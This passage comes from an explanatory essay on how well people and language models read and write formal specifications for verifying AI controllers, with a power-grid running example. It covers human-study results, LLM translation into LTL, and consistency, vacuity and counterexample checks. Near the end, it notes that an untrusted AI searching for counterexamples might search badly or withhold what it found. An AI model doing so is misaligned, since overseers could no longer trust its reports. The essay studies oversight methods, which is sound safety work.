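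Participants did much better on valid specifications than on invalid ones. When a specification allowed the blue team to lose, participants were wrong significantly more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This is the worst kind of error for an audit. An auditor who reads the grid's blackout limit might picture a well-run grid, see that it meets the limit, and never consider the controller that shuts everything down in the first hour.

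Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to get slightly more answers right (the correlation was 0.28). But the 13 who rated themselves as familiar with formal methods were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. An operator therefore can't use an auditor's confidence to decide which specifications need another look.

The format of the specifications made no significant difference to participants' accuracy either. Some specifications appeared as raw formulas, some as indented English text and others as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but they seem to have had trouble working out the consequences of the rules even when the symbols had been translated into words.

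These volunteers were new to the game and had no software to help. Professional auditors would have more time and would know the system, so the 45% figure shouldn't be applied to them directly. But a specification for a national grid would be far longer, and PCTL has nested probability thresholds that make it hard to read, which STL lacks. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. None had tested the claim on anyone except its authors.

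Adding more auditors may help less than expected. Suppose each of three auditors overlooks a flaw with probability 0.6. If their errors are independent, all three overlook it with probability 0.22. If they all stop at the first plan that works, they will tend to overlook the same flaws, and that probability could be as high as 0.6. It would be better to give one auditor the sole task of finding a harmful policy that meets the specification.

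People also misread formulas at a more basic level. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied students and researchers through three written surveys and one think-aloud round. They asked participants to translate between LTL and English and to judge whether particular runs satisfied a formula. According to Siu and colleagues, participants made many mistakes when writing formulas but tended to translate them into English well. Some misunderstood "finally" (the operator F) and "until", and others left out F or G or added one by accident.

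For example, the "until" operator (U) in "running U shutdown" requires the shutdown to happen, though the formula sounds as if it only requires the grid to keep running unless it shuts down safely. The four-state grid satisfies the formula with probability 0.9, while a perfect grid that runs forever satisfies it with probability 0. An engineer who set a high threshold on this formula would therefore reject the better grid.

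Siu and colleagues reanalysed the judgements about runs and found that those participants matched runs to formulas more accurately than participants in their own study had judged plans. This may be partly because the participants who judged runs chose between two answers instead of three and all already knew some LTL. Checking one run is also easier than thinking about every run that a formula permits. Runs that violated the formula were still harder to judge than runs that satisfied it, and in one round, correct answers about them did not significantly outnumber wrong ones.

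Siu and colleagues describe similar results for Z, an older specification language for software. One group of students in a specification course identified symbols correctly 89% of the time, but interpreted logical implications correctly only 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time. In a separate set of experiments, years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training, and trained computer scientists often fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when a specification referred to familiar objects. The label "blackout" may therefore be riskier than a meaningless symbol, because readers bring their own idea of a blackout to it.

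### Language models as translators

If people make most of their mistakes when they write formulas, a language model could write them instead. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) presents Req2LTL, which uses the language model GPT-4o to break an English requirement into parts and then assembles them into an LTL formula. On three academic benchmarks, the formula matched the reference answer exactly in 94.5% to 96.7% of cases. An earlier method, NL2TL, scored 96.0% to 96.5%, and two others scored around 90%.

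These scores are high, but the benchmarks use short, regular formulas with abstract placeholders. Specifications also contain many requirements. If each translation is right with probability 0.95 and the errors are independent, a document with 50 requirements is translated entirely correctly with probability only 0.08. Exact matching can also be too strict, since it counts "never a blackout" as wrong if the reference has the equivalent "always no blackout".

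*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) tested how well several language models translate English into linear temporal logic without worked examples. Their success rate fell as the formulas grew longer, as temporal operators were nested more deeply, and as the automaton needed to check a formula became larger. The length of the English sentence predicted success less consistently, so a short sentence such as "never enter a state from which trouble is likely" can be harder to translate than a long list of simple prohibitions.

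Real requirements are also less tidy than those in most benchmarks. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) compares several models' translations of 15 requirements from real documents with formulas already written by hand. It emphasizes small, cheap models, including one that a company with confidential documents could run on its own computers. Fifteen requirements are enough to reveal kinds of mistakes but too few to estimate an error rate precisely. If a model got 14 of them right, a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 68% to nearly 100%.

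Each model in that experiment must also explain its formula in plain language. The explanation is easier for a reviewer to read, but if the model misinterpreted the requirement, the explanation may repeat the mistake. An ordinary program could instead translate the formula literally into English, which would at least keep the explanation faithful to the formula. The capture-the-flag experiment suggests that even a faithful translation isn't enough for a good audit.

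All three studies use LTL, so they don't test whether a language model puts a probability threshold in the right place. On an MDP, a translator would also have to choose between P≤0.03 and ¬P>0.03, which look similar but have different meanings. When a language model writes a level 5 specification, a person has to catch this kind of mistake, and the evidence suggests that people need help to do so.

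### Checks on the specification itself

Software can check some features of a specification, such as its consistency, before anyone uses it to judge a controller. A specification is consistent if some behaviour could satisfy all its requirements at once. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) presents a consistency check for STL formulas with time limits. A tableau is a tree of cases that separates what must hold now from what must hold later. A branch closes if it leads to a contradiction, and if every branch closes, the requirements are inconsistent. Chodil and Kučera proved that no consistency check can work on every PCTL formula. A check may still succeed on many practical ones.

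A consistent specification can still be wrong. Suppose one team requires every strained grid to return to normal within two hours, and another requires every strained grid to stay out of the normal state for three hours so that equipment can cool. A strained grid can't meet both requirements, but a consistency check would accept them because a grid that is never strained meets both. Adding the requirement that the grid become strained at some point exposes the conflict.

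This is an example of vacuity, where a formula is true for a reason that its author didn't intend. A common test replaces part of a formula with something impossible to satisfy. If the formula still holds, that part made no difference.

For example, an operator might require that, with probability at least 0.8, every strained hour in the next 24 is followed by a normal one. This has probability 0.801 on the grid, so the requirement holds. Replacing "followed by a normal one" with "false" leaves only the runs that are never strained, which have a total probability of 0.08, so the requirement fails. The part about recovery therefore affects the result. If somebody had misspelled the label "strained" in the model, both versions would have had probability 1, and the test would have revealed the mistake.

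Neither check would find the controller that shuts the grid down in its first hour. To find it, engineers can run a program that searches for an undesirable policy that still meets the specification, such as the one that delivers the least electricity within the blackout limit. The program would return the immediate shutdown, and anyone could see that the specification was missing a requirement. The engineers might then require the grid to keep running for 24 hours with probability at least 0.8. The original controller meets this requirement, since it keeps the grid running that long with probability 0.808, but so does a controller that behaves identically for 24 hours and then shuts the grid down permanently.

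Each such counterexample reveals one gap, but no number of them proves the specification is complete. They help with the bias Siu and colleagues found, because auditors no longer have to imagine the harmful policy themselves. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also proposes using narrow AI systems to find surprising consequences and counterexamples. An untrusted AI system can safely do part of this work, since an ordinary verifier can confirm that a policy meets the specification and a person can then judge whether it is acceptable. If the system reports no counterexamples, that is much weaker evidence, because it may have searched badly or withheld what it found.

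A program can also help people decide which of two formulas they mean, such as one that names the strained state or one that excludes any state with a high next-hour risk. It could vary the transition probabilities until the two formulas gave different results, then show the operator that grid and ask whether it should pass. Siu and colleagues similarly recommend letting people choose between several specifications, with example runs shown beside each one. They add that researchers should test such aids before claiming that they work.

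Counterexamples can only involve things that the world model includes. If the model has no hospitals, a search can't find a policy that meets the blackout limit but leaves a hospital without power. Auditors therefore have to examine the list of states and labels as well as the formula, and ask people who depend on the grid what the list leaves out.
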